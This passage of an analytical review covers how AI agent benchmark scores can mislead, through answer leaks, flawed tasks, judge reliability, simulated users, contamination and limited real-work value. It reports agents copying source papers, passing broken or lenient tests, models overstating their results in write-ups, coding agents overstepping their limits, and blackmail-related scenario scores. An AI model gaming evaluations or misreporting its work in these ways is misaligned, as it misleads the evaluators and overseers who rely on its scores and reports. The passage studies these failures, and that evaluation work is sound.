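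On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, agents did use what they found. Of the 494 passing attempts by GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6, an LLM judge attributed 331 (also 67%) to a shortcut. Usually the agent had found the paper behind the problem and copied its solution. In a human-labelled sample, the judge identified 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones, so the true share is probably higher. Searching for the source may not break any rule, but the score then measures the ability to find the paper rather than scientific reasoning.

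The rates for the other benchmarks ranged from 0% to 22%. They are weak evidence of how common shortcuts are, because some of the samples contained only attempts that already looked suspicious. Four of the five test sets with no findings were internal, and their answers were presumably never public.

In the five cases where Shao and colleagues could compare scores with and without the shortcut, it raised the score by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, the grader gave full marks to an empty submission.

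### Did the answer come from the agent's own work?

An agent that comes across the answer to a problem might have solved the problem without it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) tested this with 135 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. Three open models answered each question in three conditions: with the normal sources, with an added source that stated the correct answer, and with a matching source that stated a wrong answer. Each model used four interfaces, so it made 540 attempts per condition.

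| Model | Normal sources | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The models scored 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. An extra document alone can't explain the gap, because both conditions had one. Part of the gap comes from the wrong answer, which lowered each model's score by 7 to 8 points compared with the normal sources.

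The leak also hid a difference between models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.0 points higher than Qwen2.5-14B with the normal sources, but 0.6 points lower when both could find the leaked answer, which is well within the margin of error.

Luo and Peng then divided the answer between two sources, neither sufficient alone. The two models they tested still did 11.8 and 14.6 points better with correct information than with wrong information. But an automatic detector that looked for one source covering both question and answer stopped working. Before the change, it ranked a leaked success above a genuine one at least 92% of the time. Afterwards, it did so only 38% and 14% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

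The experiment used small models from 2024, and the researchers planted the answers themselves. Evaluators can use its method to test whether a score depends on a leak, but the experiment doesn't show how often leaks occur.

### Correcting flawed tasks

Many tasks have simpler faults. Princeton's page on *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. Its page on the other 26, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists the kinds of error. For example, some answer keys require the agent to cancel a flight when the rules forbid it, and some tasks use past dates that make the requested action impossible.

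Flawed tasks can lower a model's score, but a model can also pass them. Princeton's leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* gives OpenAI's o4-mini 56%, or 28 of the 50 tasks. Only 26 of the 50 were sound, so o4-mini must have passed at least two flawed ones.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the tasks and released a corrected set, τ-bench Verified. In March 2026, the maintainers of Yao and colleagues' benchmark also released corrected tasks and marked the original version as outdated. Gemini 3 Flash's scores of 82% to 94% are on corrected tasks, but it is a much newer model than o4-mini, so comparing their results doesn't show how much the corrections affected scores.

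Audits of software-repair benchmarks found that the tests accept some wrong solutions and reject some correct ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and the review found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that it left out. If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

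Other tests were too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to the same benchmark, and these rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had previously passed, or about 20%. The leading agent, with an original score of 78.8%, fell to fifth place. Stricter tests can go wrong as well. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the SWE-ABS team had to correct its new tests for 53 tasks, because they were tied to how the original programmers had written the fix. (Passing even good tests doesn't guarantee that a human reviewer would accept the code.)

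OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the company's earlier recommendation to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Software flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. In two separate reviews of the flagged tasks, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken, and engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken.

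If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks worth at least 10 points. It may have passed them because the tests were lenient, because its solution happened to meet an unstated requirement, or because it had memorized the original fix.

Repairing a benchmark can make its impossible tasks solvable. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks in version 2.1. In one, the instructions specified one dialect of a database language and the tests required another. After the changes, several tasks that no agent had solved became solvable, and no unsolved task remained.

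### How accurate are LLM judges?

Evaluators check an LLM judge by having people grade the same attempts. The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of attempts where the judge and the human graders give the same verdict. This measure can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 95% of attempts fail, a judge that marks every attempt as failed agrees with accurate human graders 95% of the time.

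*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

Agreement can be high while κ is low, as in an example from *AgentLTL* (2026). A rule-based check and an LLM judge assessed whether the evidence an agent had gathered supported its answer, for 1,917 answers. The check passed 20.9% of them and the judge passed 6.4%. By chance, both would pass 0.209 × 0.064 = 1.3% and both would fail 0.791 × 0.936 = 74.0%, so P_e is 75.4% (summed before rounding). They actually agreed on 77.6%, only slightly more than chance, so κ is (0.776 − 0.754)/(1 − 0.754) = 0.09.

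Judges do much better than this on some agent tasks. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, which gave the judge short notes on each subgoal, κ between judge and human was 0.84 to 0.92. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which examined transcripts of agents working together, κ between the judge and the majority of four experts was 0.51 to 0.73, depending on the type of failure.

An average agreement score can hide large differences between kinds of violation. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to look for coding agents overstepping their limits. The judge's κ with human graders was 0.85 for improper file reading, 0.37 for following instructions and about zero for two rare kinds of violation. When nearly every case is negative, chance agreement is close to 1 and a few disagreements are enough to push κ to zero, so the zeros don't prove that the judge was useless for those two kinds. Evaluators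 should therefore also report how many violations people found and how many of those the judge caught.

An LLM judge can't agree with people more than they agree with each other, unless it is compared with a consensus that averages out individual differences. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), agreement between judges and experts (κ) was 0.77 to 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts. Measured agreement also depends on the human standard chosen. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%.

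Judges have known biases, including a preference for longer answers and for text from their own model. They can also be too generous. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's judge accepted an empty reply as correct on tasks whose expected answer was "N/A". The usual remedies are:

- *A judge from another family.* The team behind *AgentLTL* used a model that was not among those under test and sampled each verdict five times.
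- *Several judges.* This protects against choosing a bad one, but may not beat the best. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges had κ values of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75 with the human consensus, and their majority vote had 0.74.
- *Less to judge.* Ai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SciVisAgentBench*, leave whatever they can to fixed checks of code and images.
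- *A fair comparison with people.* For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts graded 100 trajectories without seeing the judge's verdicts, using exactly the information that the judge had.

### The simulated customer

Mistakes by the language model that plays the customer in τ-bench can also change the agent's score. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven customer models. Without the weakest of these, GPT-5.4-mini, the range was half as wide, from 72.0% to 79.6%.

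In 24.4% of the agent's successes, the customer had broken its own instructions. The most common breach was giving information too early, such as opening with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to ask for. This barely changed the success rate, but it made the task easier, and the agent made about one fewer tool call on average in successful attempts. Customers abandoned their goal or accepted the wrong outcome much less often, but when they did, the agent's success rate fell by an average of 52 percentage points.

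The 24.4% is uncertain because one model wrote the criteria for these breaches and applied them, and a person checked only a small sample. Studies that count only serious errors find far fewer. Shi and colleagues had people read 194 conversations from τ-Banking, and only four contained a customer error that could have prevented success. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), 4 of 312 simulated replies were wrong, yet the same agent scored 39.2% with one simulated user and 44.5% with another.

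Clearer instructions can keep the customer from breaking the rules of the conversation. *BizAgentBench* (2026) reports that the customer broke them in 4 of 50 tasks, and in none after the researchers spelled out the order of the customer's actions. Checking for violations is still necessary when the success rate is high, because a customer can help the agent reach the right end state by skipping steps, as *ARGUS* (2026) illustrates.

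Even a simulated customer that follows its instructions perfectly may not behave like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tests this directly by replacing the simulated customer with real people and leaving the agent, tasks and scoring unchanged. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

### Contamination

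*Contamination* means that a model's training data included the test tasks or their solutions. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its tasks come from public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and adjusted its approach along the way. All three models reproduced the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both when given only a task's identification number.

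Success on tasks that should be nearly impossible is a better clue to how much a score depends on memory than a model's ability to recite solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks, and in its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a later version of the software in which the required feature appeared. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score on the 500 tasks.

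Another check is to compare a model's performance on tasks published before and after its training data ends. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes a test of GPT-4 on programming problems. The model regularly solved easy problems published before September 5, 2021, but none published later.

Evaluators can also change the tasks, as with the renamed planning domains. Roig built his own benchmark for a company that sells AI software. It fills 19 templates with random values and files, so no model is given the same test twice, though the type of task may still be familiar.

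A lower score on new tasks doesn't prove contamination either, because the new tasks may be harder. Gemini 3 Flash scored 82–94% on three τ-bench domains and 28–61% on new tasks that Keren and colleagues generated for the same domains. They deliberately made the new tasks harder, with vaguer customers and misleading records, and included more varied combinations of tools.

### Harness and budget

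Changing the harness changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on WebArena-Pro by nearly 19 points and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 35. Limits on steps, tokens, time and computing power have similar effects, so a low score may mean only that the agent reached one of these limits. Some of the faults that Terminal-Bench corrected were mismatches in computing resources.

A score therefore belongs to one combination of model, harness and budget. To compare models, evaluators should hold both the harness and the budget fixed. To find the most a model can do, they can raise the budget until the score stops improving. Princeton's leaderboard lists the harness, reasoning setting, cost and number of runs beside each score. o4-mini scored 56% with a basic tool-calling harness and the "high" reasoning setting, in one run that cost $11.36. With one run of 50 tasks, the standard error is about 7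 points.

### What a result should report

Eight of the ten benchmarks in Zhu and colleagues' audit came without any acknowledgement of their weaknesses, and none met every criterion for reporting. Their checklist and the later audits suggest that a well-validated result should include:

- the ability under test, and the scores of a do-nothing agent and a reference solution
- how many tasks people checked, how many were faulty, and how far the remaining faults could move the score
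- for an LLM judge, which model it was, its κ with people on each criterion, how well the people agreed with each other, and how common each verdict was
- for a simulated user, which model it was and how often its errors could have decided the outcome
- what the agent could search or read, whether the solutions were public, and what checks for contamination and shortcuts found
- the harness, the tools, every limit on the agent, the number of runs, the cost and the margin of error

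Evaluators should also keep the trajectories, submissions and grading records. Without them, Shao and colleagues could not have distinguished an agent that used a shortcut from one that didn't use it.

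## Do the scores predict success in real work?

Even a benchmark with no faulty tasks would leave open how useful its successes are. The most direct way to find out is to take work that has passed an automatic test and show it to the people who would have to use it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.)

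### Passed by the tests, rejected by the maintainers

Four programmers who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 fixes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The fixes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers decided whether to accept each fix or ask for changes, as they would in their normal work, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written it.

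The models passed the hidden tests in 265 of 475 attempts (56%). The maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points lower on average, so they would have used about 21% of the attempts as delivered.

METR also mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had adopted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Dividing the models' acceptance rate by 0.68 to adjust for this strictness reduces the gap to 24 points. Even with that adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the models' fixes that passed the tests.

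The comparison with people puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because a human programmer normally gets comments and revises the code before a project adopts it, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting might solve many of the problems.

The maintainers rejected some fixes over style, but rejected others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Models with higher test scores didn't always produce more usable work. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 problems, compared with 51 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its fixes. Most of the additional fixes that passed had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed only three more problems than Opus 4, and its main improvement was in code quality,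 which the tests don't measure.

METR also found that acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This is weak evidence because the standard error is 5.5 points and the difference was reversed in one of the three projects.

An earlier METR review looked at 18 much harder tasks. The human solutions to these changed over 500 lines of code on average, compared with 17 lines in the later study. METR's own staff judged the work of a single model. METR says agents' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

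### What agents finish inside AI companies

AI developers can also count how often agents finish the work that employees give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's November report. Of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

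Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide for someone who needs agents for only one of these kinds of work.

These are real tasks, but the measurement is rougher than on a benchmark. According to OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI agent classified the outcome of each session, and the task lengths were estimates of how long a person would need. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. If those were mostly failures, the published success rates are too high. The November figures use an updated method.

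OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. Even with the same model, the success rate would rise if researchers learned which tasks agents handle well, and fall if they began to trust agents with harder work.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, weighted by human working time. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The 26% is a share of all the work, whereas OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so an agent could succeed at every task it was given and still lead only a small part of the work.

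### Hours on the benchmark, minutes in the office

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts based on METR's time horizons. METR has not measured all the models that the companies use, so he estimates their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By this estimate, the benchmark horizon at 80% success is 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as in Google's.

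He also reports much larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. These divide an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, for the most capable models on September 1, by the horizons in the internal data, so they partly reflect differences between models. The ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and about 9 minutes for Google.

The twelve-minute figure is consistent with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. METR's curve can be fitted to OpenAI's two success rates for each month by placing each task-length band at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

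| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the result for October is close to Naam's. It also suggests that the gap depends heavily on the success rate chosen. At 50%, OpenAI's implied horizon is about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR reports for the best public models.

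The same is true of the pace of growth. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. In the table, the 80% horizon hardly changes between March and October, but the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which is not very far from METR's 3.6 months.

Naam acknowledges three objections: that ECI may not be the best measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. The first matters because he estimates his benchmark figures by converting ECI scores into hours, and any error in that conversion would also affect his ratios. Even for a model that METR has tested, the choice of curve can change the 80% horizon by a factor of two. An error of that size would still leave a 33-fold gap at more than 16-fold.

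Impossible tasks could explain more of it. Suppose 15% of the requests can't succeed, perhaps because a file is missing or the experiment can't work. An agent then has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones (0.80/0.85) to succeed at 80% of all requests. On METR's curve with β = 1, the impossible requests cut the 80% horizon by 75% but the 50% horizon by only 30%. METR removes such tasks from its set when it finds them, but an office can't remove them from its work.

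METR's tasks also differ from OpenAI's in that they come with complete instructions, while a colleague's request may depend on last week's conversation. If the agent has to ask about that conversation, OpenAI no longer counts the task as completed without intervention. Task lengths may not be comparable either, because METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, its tasks are harder than METR's tasks of the same length.

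An agent's horizon may depend heavily on how precisely its task is specified. When Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, Cotra judged that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on some extremely well-specified software projects, such as writing a C compiler. If precise specifications can lengthen a horizon about eightfold, vague ones could plausibly shorten it by a similar factor.

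These objections weaken the claim that METR's measurements are wrong, because those measurements cover a different kind of task. But the objections don't justify the forecasts Naam mainly criticizes, which apply the benchmark's horizons directly to office work.

### Work that needs judgement

Kinniment and colleagues included some less tidy tasks in METR's November update. In one, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

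On the first task, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends to remain hard to establish on work like this, which no program can grade.

Difficulty of grading can't be the only reason that models struggle with research. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a method for training AI, then measured the improvement against that of a recent human method the models had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

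The coding and optimisation tasks on which models already rival skilled people also have a measurable result. The difference may be that Epoch AI's task required a new idea. One test with one human method for comparison is weak evidence for that, but OpenAI's researchers have a similar complaint. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' research judgement and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

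### Finishing alone and speeding someone up

A company may care more about how much faster its employees work with an agent than about what the agent can finish alone. In the best-known trial of this, by METR with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. The best models at the time could already solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

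Some simple arithmetic shows how both could be true. Let T be the time a task takes a person without AI, p the agent's chance of completing it, and c the time the person spends writing the request and checking the result. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, the average time with AI is

c + (1 − p) × T.

AI saves time only if the time spent on instructions and checking (c) is less than the success rate (p) times the time the task takes without AI (T). For a three-hour task and OpenAI's success rate of 46%, the agent saves time if instructions and checking take less than 83 minutes. If they take 15 minutes, the work goes 1.6 times as fast. If they take 90 minutes, the work takes 4% longer than without AI.

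An agent can also save time despite a low score. Suppose it never finishes a three-hour task alone, but reliably leaves only 30 minutes of corrections. Its success rate would be zero, yet if writing the request and checking the work take another 15 minutes, the person finishes in 45 minutes. OpenAI's September report found that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Agents may have saved plenty of time on those tasks, but the tasks don't count as completed unaided.

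The slowdown applies to tools from early 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial became less reliable because many developers refused to take part, not wanting to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered.

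Some developers who did take part held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Suppose a developer has ten four-hour tasks, and AI would cut four of them to one hour each and make no difference to the rest. All ten would take 28 hours with AI instead of 40, a true speed-up of about 1.4 times. If the developer kept those four tasks out of the trial, the results would show no speed-up.

Timing the work had become difficult too, because some developers now ran several agents at once. If three agents work on three tasks while the developer reads a fourth agent's code, there is no obvious way to divide the developer's time between the tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data suggest. It is reasonable to believe that newer models speed developers up, but the trial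 can't reliably measure by how much.

A newer design avoids some of these problems by giving everyone AI and the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't withhold a favourite task, and time spent waiting for an agent didn't count towards the eight hours.

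People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This is the advantage of one model over another, not of AI over no AI, so it can't be compared with the 20% slowdown. It also measures time, not quality. If the Opus 4.6 group made most of its progress in the first five hours, the two groups' final scripts could be almost equally fast and the speed-up would still be 1.8. The pilot used a single task with a clear numerical target, the kind of work models do best.

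A speed-up on one task also doesn't fully carry over to the whole job. If coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and becomes 1.8 times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.2 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at, all the job would be only about 1.7 times as fast. For this reason, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

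The evidence for whole companies is indirect. The Rundown AI reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI assistance explains most of the acceleration, but nobody ran a controlled experiment. OpenAI asked 101 employees what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. However, the choice was hypothetical, and developers can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

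### Time horizons outside software

METR later found that time horizons in other domains have also grown exponentially, but from very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. If a domain's horizon were 100 times shorter than the 27 hours for software, it would be 16 minutes. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that domain would reach 27 hours in about two years.

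Some domains may not keep up that pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have focused on training models in those areas, where programs can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. METR's original study also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score.

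A time horizon may not make sense in a new domain, because tasks that take people longer may not be harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots with every new set of time horizons so that readers can check whether they are. A horizon of 16 minutes would fall within the range where they found that the time people need is a poor predictor of difficulty for AI, even on software tasks.

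## Do the metrics track general intelligence or narrow task success?

A high score on software tasks would better predict performance on other kinds of work if one general ability produced it. Whether such an ability exists depends partly on how "general intelligence" is defined, and researchers use at least three definitions that require different evidence.

### What the definitions ask of a score

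Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1.

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

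Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, and so weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.001. An agent that earns half the reward in the two simpler ones and nothing in the third scores 0.078, about 80 times as much. By the same reasoning, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward.

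Nobody can calculate universal intelligence (Υ) exactly, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity (K) of every environment. A test can only sample environments, and τ-bench or Blocksworld would each supply one term of an infinite sum. To estimate Υ, evaluators would have to run the same agent in many unrelated environments, without a harness built for any of them.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill is only the product of intelligence, because developers can increase a system's skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. If two agents each complete 80% of refund tasks, one after practising on 10,000 simulated refunds and the other after reading the shop's rules once, the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's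 definition. Measuring an agent's intelligence therefore requires a record of what the model knew and practised beforehand, as well as its score. Outsiders rarely have that record for commercial models, so ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games instead.

Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale. He thinks tests should compare machines with people, because human tasks are the only range we can meaningfully assess.

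The third definition comes from psychometrics. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single ability, *g*, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. This definition concerns how scores vary together, not how high they are. A group of weak models could have a strong general factor, as long as the models that did better on one test also did better on the rest. A planning score would reflect *g* only if it correlated with scores on tests that involve no planning.

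### One factor in the scores

The usual method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. If n tests all correlate with one another at r, this first component explains a share of

(1 + (n − 1) × r)/n.

With five tests and a correlation of 0.71, the share is 77%. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 60% for five tests and 54% for twelve, so shares from different sets of tests are only roughly comparable.

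Every large analysis of language models has found a dominant first factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that it explained 66% of the variation across 12 tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reported almost 70%.

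The analyses disagree about whether the scores reflect anything besides a general factor. Researchers usually keep only the factors that are larger than random data would produce. One factor met this standard in the study of 156 models, but up to three did in *Cost-Efficient Estimation*. Ilić and Gignac's data fitted a one-factor model poorly, and they got an acceptable fit only after adding a weaker factor for some of the tests and making a few other adjustments.

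Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. The gap would probably be larger if models had separate abilities for mathematics and coding.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this pattern into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which predicts each score as

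score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is the Rasch model with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks, plus a slope for each benchmark.

The method can compare models that never took the same test. If one model took benchmarks 1 and 2 and another took benchmarks 2 and 3, benchmark 2 links them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. METR's time horizons do have a natural unit, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that giving up that unit allows Epoch to combine so many benchmarks.

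A single capability number per model predicts benchmark scores well, with an average R² of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. That number also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. Agents' success on software tasks evidently has a good deal in common with performance on ordinary question-and-answer tests.

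The index's formula assumes a single ability, so the index can't be evidence that one exists. Ho and colleagues say that the assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. The relevant evidence is how far real scores depart from the formula's predictions. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

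Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines these departures without assuming a single dimension. The first component explains about half the variation, and every benchmark listed for it has a positive weight. These are the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Office work in a simulated firm | +0.42 |
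| OSUniverse | Using a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physics from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

The five models that score highest on this component are all Claude models, hence the name, and GPT-5 scores lowest. The component is only borderline significant, and missing scores had to be filled in from similar models, but all four benchmarks with large positive weights test agents. If the component is real, a general capability score is most likely to be misleading for agent benchmarks. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns that a specialised model can be very capable in its own field despite a low general score.

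### From exam questions to customer service

If a general ability matters for agents, exam results should predict how well a model serves customers. Wang, Han and colleagues tested this in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) as part of an audit of safety benchmarks. They combined each model's scores on 500 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 198 difficult science questions from GPQA Diamond. They also ran the models on 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Across 20 models from 2024 and 2025, the rank correlation between the combined exam score and the retail score was +0.60.

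A correlation of 0.60 is substantial, given that the exam questions, unlike the customer-service tasks, involve no tools, customer or database. But with only 20 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Even if the true correlation is 0.60, the exam ranking accounts for only about a third of the variation in the agent ranking (0.60² = 0.36). Some of the rest must be noise, because each model attempted only 40 customer-service tasks.

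Models with higher exam scores tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). Wang and colleagues do not claim that a hidden general factor explains any of these correlations.

### Two planning abilities

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of two planning abilities, although one might expect a single ability because planning problems share one formal language. The study used ACPBench-Hard, which has 1,040 open-ended questions of eight kinds, drawn from 13 PDDL domains and graded by a program.

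Some of the questions concern a single step. In the three-block problem, a model might have to list the actions available at the start (pick up b, or unstack c from a). Other questions concern the whole space of possible states. A model might have to work out whether a fact could ever become true, or name a fact that every valid plan must make true along the way, such as the hand holding b.

*Multidimensional item response theory* gives each model several abilities instead of one. In a *compensatory* model, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. For two abilities, the chance of a correct answer is

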